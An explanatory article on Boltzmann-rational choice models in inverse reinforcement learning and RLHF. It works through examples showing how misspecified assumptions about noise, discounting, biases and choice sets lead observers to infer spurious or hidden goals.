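# Boltzmann-rational choice models and the errors they cause when goals are inferred from behaviour

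## How choices are turned into an estimate of a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer, either a person or a machine, watches the agent act and estimates its reward function, which gives each outcome or step a number for how much the agent wants it. The method is called inverse because in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies the reward function and a program learns behaviour that scores well on it.

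Behaviour alone is not enough to establish what an agent wants. Someone who walks past a bakery may dislike bread, may not have noticed the shop, or may have been careless. To choose among these explanations, the observer needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how an agent's reward function produces its policy (the probability of each action in each situation). The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational, or noisy-rational, model, in which the agent picks better options more often than worse ones and a single number sets how often it errs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats it as the standard account of human decisions.

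No real agent fits the model exactly. Misspecification is a difference between the behavioural model that the observer assumes and the process that produced the behaviour. It can lead the observer to infer a goal that the agent lacks (a spurious goal) or to miss one that the agent has (a hidden goal). Which of these happens depends on the details of the inference.

### One choice, and the inference run backwards

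Suppose an agent picks from a choice set, the options it could have taken and was able to consider, and its reward function gives option a the value R(a). Under the Boltzmann-rational model the probability of that option is

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′)),

where the sum runs over every option a′ in the choice set. The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the agent always takes the best one. (Some papers call β itself the temperature.) Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another shows what it commits the observer to: the odds of a over b are exp(β(R(a) − R(b))). Only the gap in value counts. With a gap of 1 the odds are about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 148 to 1 at β = 5, so the agent makes cheap mistakes often and expensive ones rarely.

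The observer has the opposite problem, since the choice is known and the reward function is not. Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

P(R | a) ∝ P(a | R) × P(R).

Here P(R) is the prior, the observer's belief in a reward function R before seeing the choice a, and P(R | a) is the posterior, the belief after seeing it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) write the inference this way in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* and include the choice set explicitly.

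Suppose an agent has one of two goals, which are equally likely before it chooses. Goal A gives option A a reward of 1 and option B a reward of 0, and goal B does the reverse. If the agent picks option A once, the posterior probability of goal A depends on β. It is 0.50 at β = 0, because a random agent's choices carry no information about its goal. It rises to 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5.

If the agent picks A three times and B once, the odds on goal A become exp(2β), because each choice of A multiplies them by exp(β) and the choice of B divides them by exp(β). The posterior probability of goal A is then 0.88 at β = 1 and over 0.9999 at β = 5. An observer who assumes the agent is reliable therefore becomes almost certain of goal A, even though a reliable agent would be very unlikely to make this mix of choices.

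That certainty depends on considering only two goals. A third possibility, equally likely beforehand, is that the agent is indifferent and gives both options reward 0. An indifferent agent produces any particular sequence of four choices with probability 1/16, or 0.0625. An agent with goal A produces this one with probability 0.105 at β = 1 but only 0.0066 at β = 5. So the observer who assumes β = 1 still favours goal A, with a posterior of about 0.58, while the observer who assumes β = 5 assigns about 0.90 to indifference and less than 0.10 to goal A. If the agent did want A and was a little careless, the second observer has mistaken it for indifferent. The effect of one contrary choice on the estimate therefore depends on both the assumed β and the goals under consideration.

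### From single choices to plans

Most behaviour comes in sequences, and an action can be worth taking for what it leads to. The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action) and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

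In this setting the Q-value takes the place of R(a). Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible ever after:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state).

Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while the right path gives nothing immediately and a reward of 2 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values are 1 for the left path and 1.8 for the right. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 therefore goes right 69% of the time. An observer who looked only at immediate rewards would take most of the agent's choices for mistakes.

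In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir put the Q-value in the exponent and apply Bayes' rule to whole reward functions. They interpret β, which they write as α, as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. They assume that the agent's policy stays the same over time, so the probabilities of successive actions multiply. The probability of the whole record is then proportional to the exponential of β times the sum of the Q-values of the actions taken.

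The output is a probability distribution over reward functions, because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with an agent that keeps returning to one state, from which it randomly either stays there or moves to one of two others. A high reward at any of the three states would explain the behaviour. The prior has to help distinguish between such explanations, and it can include real knowledge about the problem. For problems of reaching a destination, they suggest a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. In simulated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards closer to the truth than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell did. The test was relatively easy because both simulated agents were near-optimal; one had not quite finished learning, and the other looked slightly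 too few steps ahead.

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, the psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed the same calculation as a description of how people understand one another. Their opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that nobody saw. If the observer assumes that she has one fixed destination, only a low β can explain the turn, which means treating her choices as noisy. If the observer allows a richer set of goals, a change of goal or an errand on the way can also explain it. How noisy she seems therefore depends largely on which goals the observer rules out in advance.

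To test the proposal, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of "aliens" moving through a small maze with three marked goals, and stopped each animation to ask which goal the alien was heading for. In this first experiment, the model that let goals change along the way predicted the answers best, with a fitted β of 2.0. This shows that people's judgements in simple mazes follow something close to Bayes' rule combined with a softmax (the exponential formula above). The experiment did not test whether such judgements are correct when the agent is real, with a goal of its own and habits the observer has not allowed for.

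### Where the exponential comes from

The oldest justification for using exp rather than some other increasing function goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, whose 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* proposed what is now called Luce's choice axiom. In its familiar form, the axiom requires that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. One consequence, according to an obituary of Luce in Decision Science News, is the ratio rule, under which the probability of an option is its strength divided by the summed strengths of all the options. *LESS is More* (2020) traces the remaining steps. If strength is an exponential function of reward, the result is the Luce–Shepard rule. When the options are also whole courses of action, roboticists call it the Boltzmann model.

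The exponential form can be derived from a simpler assumption. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a short argument that Luce also used. It assumes that the odds of one option over another depend only on the gap d between their values, as some function ψ(d). With three options a, b and c, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. If d₁ is the gap between a and b, and d₂ the gap between b and c, then ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exp(βd) with β > 0.

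The argument needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the gap that respects the symmetry between the options will do, so the exponential is only one of many candidates. This matters because the formula is now most widely used on pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model by inferring a reward function from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the formula is called the Bradley–Terry model for pairs and the multinomial logit for larger sets.

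Economists usually derive the formula from random utility, an approach associated with Daniel McFadden. The agent adds a random error to the value of each option and always chooses the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula, and β is larger when the errors are smaller. Pitis cites John Yellott's 1977 proof of a converse, that with three or more options and independent, identically distributed errors, only Gumbel errors satisfy Luce's axiom.

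*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives another justification for the Boltzmann model. It considers a person who settles for an expected reward that falls short of the best by some amount ε. Many choice distributions fit that description. The one with the greatest entropy (the most spread out, which therefore adds no further assumption) is the Boltzmann distribution, with a β that falls as ε rises.

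Several derivations lead to the same formula, but each starts from a premise about the agent that still has to be checked, so their agreement is not evidence that the formula is true of people. Luce's axiom, for example, fails when some options are near-copies of others. Pitis uses the axioms to say how a designer might want an artificial agent to choose, whereas Luce had hoped to describe human choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that random-utility models, widely used in marketing research, are an equally intuitive account of noisy choice, and argues that inferring human values accurately requires richer models of bounded rationality.

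### Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents

The Boltzmann-rational model has two main alternatives in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines all three. Under the optimality model, the agent's policy earns the greatest possible expected reward. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Under the maximum-causal-entropy model, the agent maximises expected reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for the entropy of its own choices, so it places some value on varying its behaviour.

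Under the optimality model, a single contrary choice rules out a goal. In the example with three choices of A and one of B, the model gives goal A and goal B a probability of exactly zero, leaving indifference as the only possibility. The two noisy models are harder to tell apart because both produce exponential choice probabilities, but they differ in how the agent values the future. For a junction with two exits, worth 1 and 0, and with β and α set to 1, the table shows how each kind of agent behaves at the junction and how much it values getting there. It includes the version of the Boltzmann-rational agent that Chan and colleagues simulate, which allows for its own later mistakes.

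| Model | Chance of taking the better exit | Value of reaching the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational, with Q-values that assume perfect play later | 0.73 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational, as in Chan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.73 | 1.31 |

An observer who watched only the junction could not distinguish the noisy agents. They differ one step earlier, when they choose between a guaranteed reward of 1 and walking to the junction. With no discounting, the standard Boltzmann-rational agent walks 50% of the time, the agent that expects its own errors 43%, and the entropy-seeking agent 58%. An observer who assumes the standard model and watches the entropy-seeking agent will wrongly conclude that something at the junction is worth an extra 0.31. This spurious goal comes from a mismatch between two models that many papers treat as nearly equivalent.

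The same effect occurs on real roads. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a model in which the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The paper compares this with the Boltzmann model of single actions, using three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. A driver who chooses among whole routes takes each with probability one third, but one who chooses at each turning takes the separate route 50% of the time and the other two 25% each. If an observer assumes the whole-route model but the driver decides at each turning, the observer sees the separate route twice as often as either of the others and infers that it is worth more by ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the driver values all three equally.

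Ziebart and colleagues regard the action-level model's turn-by-turn behaviour as a defect, because the model may not make the best policy the most probable one. They compared models using GPS traces of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On withheld trips, the most likely route under their model matched 78.8% of the distance the drivers covered, against 77.3% for the action-level model and 72.4% for a model that predicts the fastest route. The advantage is statistically significant but small. Because the drivers' true reward function was unknown, the comparison shows only which model predicted routes better, not which recovered that function better. The 2008 method is also only an approximation when actions have random outcomes, a limitation that Ziebart's later causal-entropy version addresses.

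### Why choices cannot separate β from the size of the reward

In the Boltzmann formula, β and R appear only as a product, so multiplying every reward by 5 and dividing β by 5 leaves every choice probability unchanged. The same holds for plans, because scaling the rewards scales the Q-values by the same factor. According to Pitis, choice data identify only the product of inverse temperature and reward scale.

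An agent that cares a great deal and chooses carelessly therefore looks exactly like one that cares little and chooses carefully. Observing for longer doesn't help, because in the random-utility model choices show only how large the value gaps are relative to the errors, not the absolute size of either. The worked example avoided this problem only because it fixed the reward gap at 1, which gave changes in β a definite effect.

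In practice, observers fix either the scale of the rewards or the agent's assumed carelessness by convention. Ramachandran and Amir's method can cap the size of rewards. In their simulated grid worlds, Freedman and colleagues hold the reward for reaching the goal at 2.0 and let the other rewards vary. Pitis points out that RLHF developers who tune both the scale of the learned reward and the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model are tuning the same quantity twice. Such conventions are harmless as long as nobody treats the resulting numbers as measures of how strongly an agent wants something, or compares them between agents whose carelessness may differ.

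Some other changes to the reward function also have no effect on the agent's choices. A constant added to every option's reward cancels in the formula. Potential shaping also cancels. Skalse and Abate define it as adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a path starting at s, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s), which is the same for every action available in s. These ambiguities do not affect how policies are ranked, provided that β is above zero. If the observer also doubts whether the agent is trying to do well, even the sign of the reward is uncertain.

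### What the observer has to supply

This calculation depends on the observer's assumptions, including the form of the noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* points out that a fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as uniform random error, when some departures are systematic. The observer also has to decide what else the agent could have done, because the sum in the denominator includes those options.

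The observer must also make assumptions about the agent's beliefs. In the models they test, Baker and colleagues assume that the agent sees its whole environment, so it can never take a detour because it doesn't know about a shortcut. Using the Q-value also means assuming that the agent has worked out the consequences of each action if it chooses optimally from then on. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it is a strange assumption because the model is used precisely because the agent makes errors.

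Finally, the observer has to supply a value for the discount factor γ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the standard model as using exponential discounting with a fixed γ. At the fork described earlier, an agent with γ = 0.4 and β = 1 has a 45% chance of taking the right-hand path, which has a delayed reward of 2. An observer who has β and the left-hand reward correct but assumes γ = 0.9 will estimate the delayed reward at about 0.89, less than half its true value.

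## Short-sighted agents and systematic bias read as random error

An observer who overestimates an agent's discount factor underestimates delayed rewards, as at the fork, and the error grows with the length of the delay. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 8 in three steps. It values the later reward at 0.5³ × 8 = 1, so it is indifferent and takes each option half the time. An observer who knows the immediate reward but assumes γ = 0.9 infers a delayed reward R that satisfies 0.9³ × R = 1, which gives R = 1.37 rather than 8.

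The inverse temperature β does not affect this answer. In the Boltzmann formula, an even split means equal values at any β above zero. Observers therefore infer 1.37 whether they think the agent is careless or careful, and watching for longer only makes them more certain of this wrong number.

As a result, the observer misses most of the agent's large interest in the later reward. The estimate would be wrong even if impatience were part of what the agent wants, which might seem to justify a low figure, because it mispredicts the agent's choices when the delay changes. If the same reward is available after one step instead of three, the agent values it at 4 and, with β = 1, chooses it over the immediate reward 95% of the time. The observer estimates its value at 1.23 and predicts 56%.

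The same mistake can also lead an observer to infer a goal the agent doesn't have. If the observer knows that the later reward is 8 and has to estimate the immediate one, the estimate is 0.9³ × 8 = 5.83, nearly six times the true value. The short-sighted agent then seems to care much more about the immediate reward than it does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives a medical example, in which clinicians who share a goal wean patients more or less aggressively because some put more weight on immediate changes in the patient's state. An observer who assumed the same γ for all of them would wrongly conclude that their goals differed.

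### Building biases by changing one term

Impatience is one of many ways people depart systematically from their best plan. Chan and colleagues simulated agents with a range of such biases and measured how each bias affected reward inference. They used simulation because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function, so an estimate of it can't be checked.

They start from the Bellman update, the standard recipe for working out how good each state of the world is:

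V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The value of a state, V(s), is the Q-value of the best action there. A program starts with a guess for every V(s) and applies the update until the values stop changing. An agent that plans with the resulting values acts optimally. Chan and colleagues produce a biased agent by altering only one part of the formula.

| Part of the update | Bias | What the altered agent does |
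|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Noise (Boltzmann) | Replaces the best action's value with an average weighted towards better actions; β sets the weighting |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n and rescales; a large n makes the likeliest outcome look certain |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value) and rescales; a negative ω gives pessimism |
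| Reward | Loss aversion | Shrinks large gains and losses with a logarithm, then multiplies losses by c |
| Sum of present and future | Attention to extremes | Cares about the most intense moment on a path more than about the total |
| Discounting | Myopia | Uses a lower γ, or looks only h steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply over the near future and gently over the far future |

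Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength, and the bias can be severe. An optimist with ω = 3.16 who faces an even chance of 1 or 0 plans as if the chance of 1 were 96%. Only the change in the first row produces random error. A myopic agent makes the same mistake every time it faces the same situation, whereas mistakes in the Boltzmann model vary randomly.

### Worse than ignoring the behaviour

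The main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. In three of the states, the reward could take any of four values, which gave the observer 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched between 3 and 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so none of the error came from approximate inference. Chan and colleagues scored the result by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer finally assigns to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and with 64 equally likely candidates, an observer who ignores the behaviour scores ln 64, or 4.16.

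They then compared an observer who knew the agent's bias with one who always assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10. The second observer did much worse, and could even give the true reward function less probability after seeing the behaviour than the prior had given it. Using the wrong model also hurt inference far more than facing a more biased agent did, since results differed comparatively little between biases when the observer knew which one it was facing.

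A second environment that shows how this happens is a five-by-five grid of ice, with holes that give a reward of −10 and two cells with rewards between 0 and 4. The agent slips sideways on one move in five. In one layout, an agent that looks at most four steps ahead does not see the farther reward, so it walks to the nearer one. The Boltzmann observer reasons that a competent planner would take this route only if the farther reward were not much larger. If the farther reward is much larger, the observer misses the agent's main goal and treats its steady walk to the nearer cell as good evidence for the wrong conclusion.

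Chan and colleagues tested observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, such as one who knows that an agent is myopic but misjudges how far ahead it looks. In many cases, these observers did much better than the Boltzmann observer. Observers also beat the Boltzmann observer when they confused the two kinds of myopia, assuming a low γ for an agent that actually stopped planning after h steps, or the reverse. These results suggest that inference may not need an exact model of each person's biases, but the observers had to be told which family of bias to look for, and each simulated agent had only one.

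### How a bias can reveal a goal

Chan and colleagues also found that an observer can learn more from a biased agent than from a rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly. In the random problems, this held for every type of bias except loss aversion, at one or more strengths and given enough data. With 30 steps, optimism at ω = 3.16 gave the best results, and the control bias at n = 0.1 came second. This setting of the control bias produces the opposite of an illusion of control, because the agent treats an 80% chance as about 53%.

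Behaviour carries information about a goal only if different goals would have led to different behaviour. Suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth 1, 2 or 3. A perfect agent takes the valuable option every time, so an observer cannot tell from its choices which of the three values is correct. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, and an observer who sees enough choices can tell these rates apart. Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can identify the reward completely in cases where optimal behaviour gives no information about it.

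The proof depends on the observer knowing β. Choices determine only the product of β and the reward, so an observer who doesn't know from another source how careless the agent is gains no extra information.

Their driving task is more lifelike. A simulated driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, between two slower cars, while keeping to a target speed. The observer has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver that plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. A driver that plans three or five steps ahead does the same when the weight is low, but swerves off the road to overtake the car in front when the weight is high enough. The swerve therefore gives the observer information about the weight that the seven-step driver's merge does not.

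| Planning horizon | Information gained about the speed weight | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Return from acting on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The first column of results comes from Bayesian inference over the four weights. A gain of 0.696 is about ln 2, the gain from narrowing four equally likely candidates down to two. The observer learns almost nothing from the seven-step driver. The other two columns come from a different algorithm, which searches for the single best-fitting set of weights for all the driver's concerns. A similarity of 1 means the estimate has the right proportions, and a return of 1 means acting on it is as good as acting on the true weights. Chan and colleagues gave this algorithm an advantage by starting its search at the true weights, but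 with the seven-step driver it still drifted to a similarity of 0.350. Acting on that estimate still achieved 0.856 of the best return, so performance on the original task is a weak check on whether the observer has understood the goal.

In both analyses the observer knew the driver's planning horizon exactly. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might one day learn to act short-sightedly on purpose when demonstrating a task to a robot, which would reveal more about what they want. They did not test this on people. The grid also suggests a limit. A bias may make behaviour more informative about one part of a goal but uninformative about another, since the behaviour of an agent that never considers the farther reward cannot reveal how large that reward is.

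### Temptation and false beliefs

People's impatience also changes as a reward comes closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay d keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how steep the discounting is. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, they prefer the $100 they can have that day to the $110 they would get the next.

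*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives the example of an agent deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits on the step after that has a reward of 30. The agent divides a reward n steps away by n + 1, so the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, and the agent prefers it to going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the agent prefers to go home. A naive agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, so it buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated agent foresees it and doesn't buy the membership. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan. All three have the same reward function. An observer who assumes consistent discounting can explain the naive agent's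 purchase only as a random error or as a sign that the agent values the membership itself.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for such explanations. It uses Bayes' rule to compare combinations of hypotheses about the agent's reward function, beliefs about the world, discount rate, noise level, and type, which can be time-consistent, naive about its own time inconsistency, or sophisticated about it. The motivating example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

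The test environment is a small grid with places to eat. In one episode the agent takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. An agent that wanted donuts from the start would probably have gone to an identical store that was closer, so the observer concludes that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, it must value the café more than the donuts, because it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts when it passed the store. In another episode the agent takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut store. This could be a sophisticated agent avoiding temptation. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, it could also be an agent that wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

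In the most telling case, the agent eats at the donut store in two episodes and at the café in one. Evans and colleagues' observer gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because avoiding temptation would explain the long detour on the café visit. The probability is higher when the observer's prior gives less weight to high noise. An observer without hyperbolic discounting infers from the number of visits that the agent prefers donuts, and treats the detour, the most deliberate behaviour on record, as random error.

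Evans and colleagues also asked people to judge the same episodes. When 120 participants knew that the agent was well informed and had already seen it choose the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both the donut stop and the detour. Without that background, participants rated false beliefs and plain preferences as better explanations, which matched the model's results. In the three-episode case, 54% of 50 participants thought that the agent preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but the margin of error is 7 points, so the result does not establish that most people would agree. Human judgement is also a doubtful standard here, because it shows only that the inference is a natural one to make. The agent was a drawing on a grid, so it had no actual preferences to check the answer against.

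*More Than Irrational* (2025) adds imperfect memory to the explanations for apparently irrational behaviour. It infers the agent's limits from what the agent does. It assumes, for simplicity, that the agent and the observer both know how the environment works.

An observer who models an agent's discounting correctly may still be unable to identify its goal. The paper with the gym example proves that, in almost any environment where episodes end, unlimited data from an agent with one way of discounting can leave the reward function too ambiguous to determine what a planner with a different discount factor should do. For example, the agent with γ = 0.5 assigns a value of 1 to a reward of 8 in three steps, 4 in two steps or 2 in one step, so an observer cannot tell from its choice at the start which of them lies ahead. A helper who plans on the agent's behalf with γ = 0.9 values them at 5.83,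 3.24 and 1.80. If the alternative is a reward of 4 now, the helper should wait in the first case but not in the others. Chan and colleagues' observers avoided much of this ambiguity because they knew which three states could hold a reward.

### Fitting β instead of assuming it

Chan and colleagues' Boltzmann observer had a fixed β of 10, so it assigned mistakes a low probability. Some of the inference error in their tests may therefore come from overestimating the agent's rationality rather than from the Boltzmann form itself. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) addresses this possibility by estimating β from data while keeping the Boltzmann model, even for agents with systematic biases.

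Ghosal and colleagues' method has a calibration stage, in which the observer gives the agent a known reward function, watches what it does, and picks the β that makes this behaviour most probable. In the simulations, the observer used four calibration rewards with five pieces of feedback each, then used the fitted β to infer the agent's unknown reward function. The environment was a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, with 1,000 candidate reward functions that gave each colour a value. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the observer's estimate leads to behaviour as good as the true reward function would, and 1 means behaviour no better than acting at random.

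When the simulated agent really was Boltzmann-rational and very noisy, using the fitted β clearly beat using a default of β = 1 and came close to using the true value. Overestimating β did serious harm, but underestimating it did little. As in the example with three choices of A and one of B, an observer who assumes too high a β rejects the true reward function after a few mistakes, and may then settle on one under which those mistakes were good choices.

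Assuming a low β can distort the estimated reward function even when the agent is perfect, although Ghosal and colleagues also argue that it does no harm in this case because the true reward function still fits the data best. Suppose option A is worth 0.5 to an agent and option B is worth 0. A perfect agent picks A. At β = 1, this choice has probability 0.62 under the true reward function but 0.73 under one that values A at 1, so an observer who assumes β = 1 will favour the exaggerated value. Both functions rank A above B, so the error need not affect what the observer does next. Consistent with this, underestimating β in the simulations left regret about the same but made the estimated rewards less accurate.

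In the harder test, agents were myopic or paid too much attention to extremes, and fitting β lowered regret compared with the default of β = 1. For an agent with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for an observer who knew the biases exactly. The last two figures are close given their error ranges of 0.08 and 0.10. Raising the default to β = 5 made the default observer worse at learning from myopic agents, and lowering it to 0.5 brought its performance closer to that of the other two observers. Treating an agent's choices as less reliable can therefore undo a good part of the error that a bias causes in inference, which supports the suspicion about β = 10. But the two studies used different environments and reward scales, so the results do not show how much of Chan and colleagues' loss a fitted β would have recovered.

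In the user study, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers supplied the rewards, so they knew the right answer, which is rare in studies of people. Demonstrations were deliberately hard because the grid advanced six steps a second and participants who pressed nothing kept sliding in the same direction. Participants had no time limit when comparing two finished paths. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly.

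The largest benefit came when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001), because an observer who knows that someone demonstrates badly but compares options well can ask for comparisons. Underestimating β can do harm in that setting by leading the observer to overlook the more reliable source. These results are promising but come from 35 trials by only seven people. The errors were also mostly slips under time pressure, which are closer to random noise than the simulated biases are.

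### What a fitted β cannot repair

For optimistic agents, the fitted β did no better than the default, and regret rose as the bias became stronger. To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues computed the best β for each possible reward function. For myopic agents it barely changed from one reward function to another, so a value learned in calibration still applied later. The best β for optimistic agents did vary, and at the strongest bias settings no combination of reward function and β described the agent's behaviour well.

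The Boltzmann model can also fit behaviour closely and still lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. With very short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), the fit was close and the fitted β was stable, yet the observer did worse than one who knew about the bias. All the candidate reward functions fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the observer could not tell from the data which was correct.

The impatient agent from the start of this discussion shows why adjusting β cannot correct for a wrong discount factor. Suppose the agent has β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 calibrates β on a known choice between 1 now and 12 in three steps. The agent values the later reward at 1.5 and takes it 62% of the time. The observer thinks the later reward is worth 7.75 more than the immediate one, so he explains the weak preference with a β of about 0.065. The agent then chooses between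 two immediate rewards that differ by 1, and takes the better one 73% of the time. Using the calibrated β, the observer concludes that they differ by 15.5. He also still infers a value of 1.37 for the delayed reward of 8.

Fitting also fails when a bias makes people choose wrongly most of the time. Suppose that three out of four people prefer the worse of two answers because of a common fallacy. The Boltzmann model fits this split by assigning the worse answer a reward that is higher by (ln 3)/β. Changing β changes the size of that gap but never its direction. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gives the general result that the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right behaviour in the long run only if the agent takes its best actions most often.

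*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tested this on language models. The researchers took questions that tempt people into known fallacies and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then used it to train a language model. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0, the language model answered about 1.7% of questions correctly on the larger of two test sets, compared with 42.4% before this training. Random values of β did no better. The reward model had learned the spurious goal of favouring fallacies, and training against it led the language model to produce them.

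Their remedy gives each comparison its own β. A second language model, the judge, estimates how likely it is that a bias explains the annotator's choice, and β falls towards zero as that estimate rises, so suspect choices have little influence. Accuracy rose to 67.6%, but the improvement depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it was close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. The method also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its estimates were reversed. It therefore relied on outside knowledge about which choices to distrust, which no amount of preference data could have supplied. The annotators were also simulated, and real annotators' biases may be harder to recognise.

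Other models vary β within a single choice. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, since a person demonstrating a task to a robot may attend closely to one feature and overlook another. With a single β, a feature the person overlooked looks like one they don't care about. The values also differ between a person's first demonstrations and later ones that the robot requests about a particular feature.

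The main alternative is to model the bias directly. Recent evidence from people shows that this improves prediction more clearly than it improves the estimate of the goal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model lets a person look different distances ahead in different situations. On episodes held back from training, it predicted the participant's next action 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes people plan without a horizon. In the highway task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

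The two methods inferred similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Repeated runs of a single method agreed only slightly better than the two methods did for crossing, and about as well for overtaking. A program that imitated the participants without inferring any reward predicted their actions better than either method, with 68.9% accuracy for crossing and 79.4% for overtaking. Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of what each participant wanted, so they cannot tell which method's inferred rewards are closer to the truth.

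## A wrong assumption about which options the agent had

An observer who is wrong about which options an agent had can infer the wrong goals, even if the agent has no bias. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shop stocks an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain pack that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot watching her assumes that she compared the two packs, so it infers that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

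Suppose the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer the flashy pack or the cheap one, and that either way the gap in value ΔR satisfies βΔR = 3. The Boltzmann formula gives her purchase of the flashy pack a probability of 0.95 if she prefers it and 0.05 if she prefers the cheap one, so the robot becomes 95% sure that she prefers the flashy pack. If the robot had known that she noticed only the flashy pack, the sum in the denominator would have had a single term, and the purchase would have had a probability of 1 under either preference. The correct posterior is 50%, the same as the prior, because a choice from one option gives no evidence about which pack she prefers.

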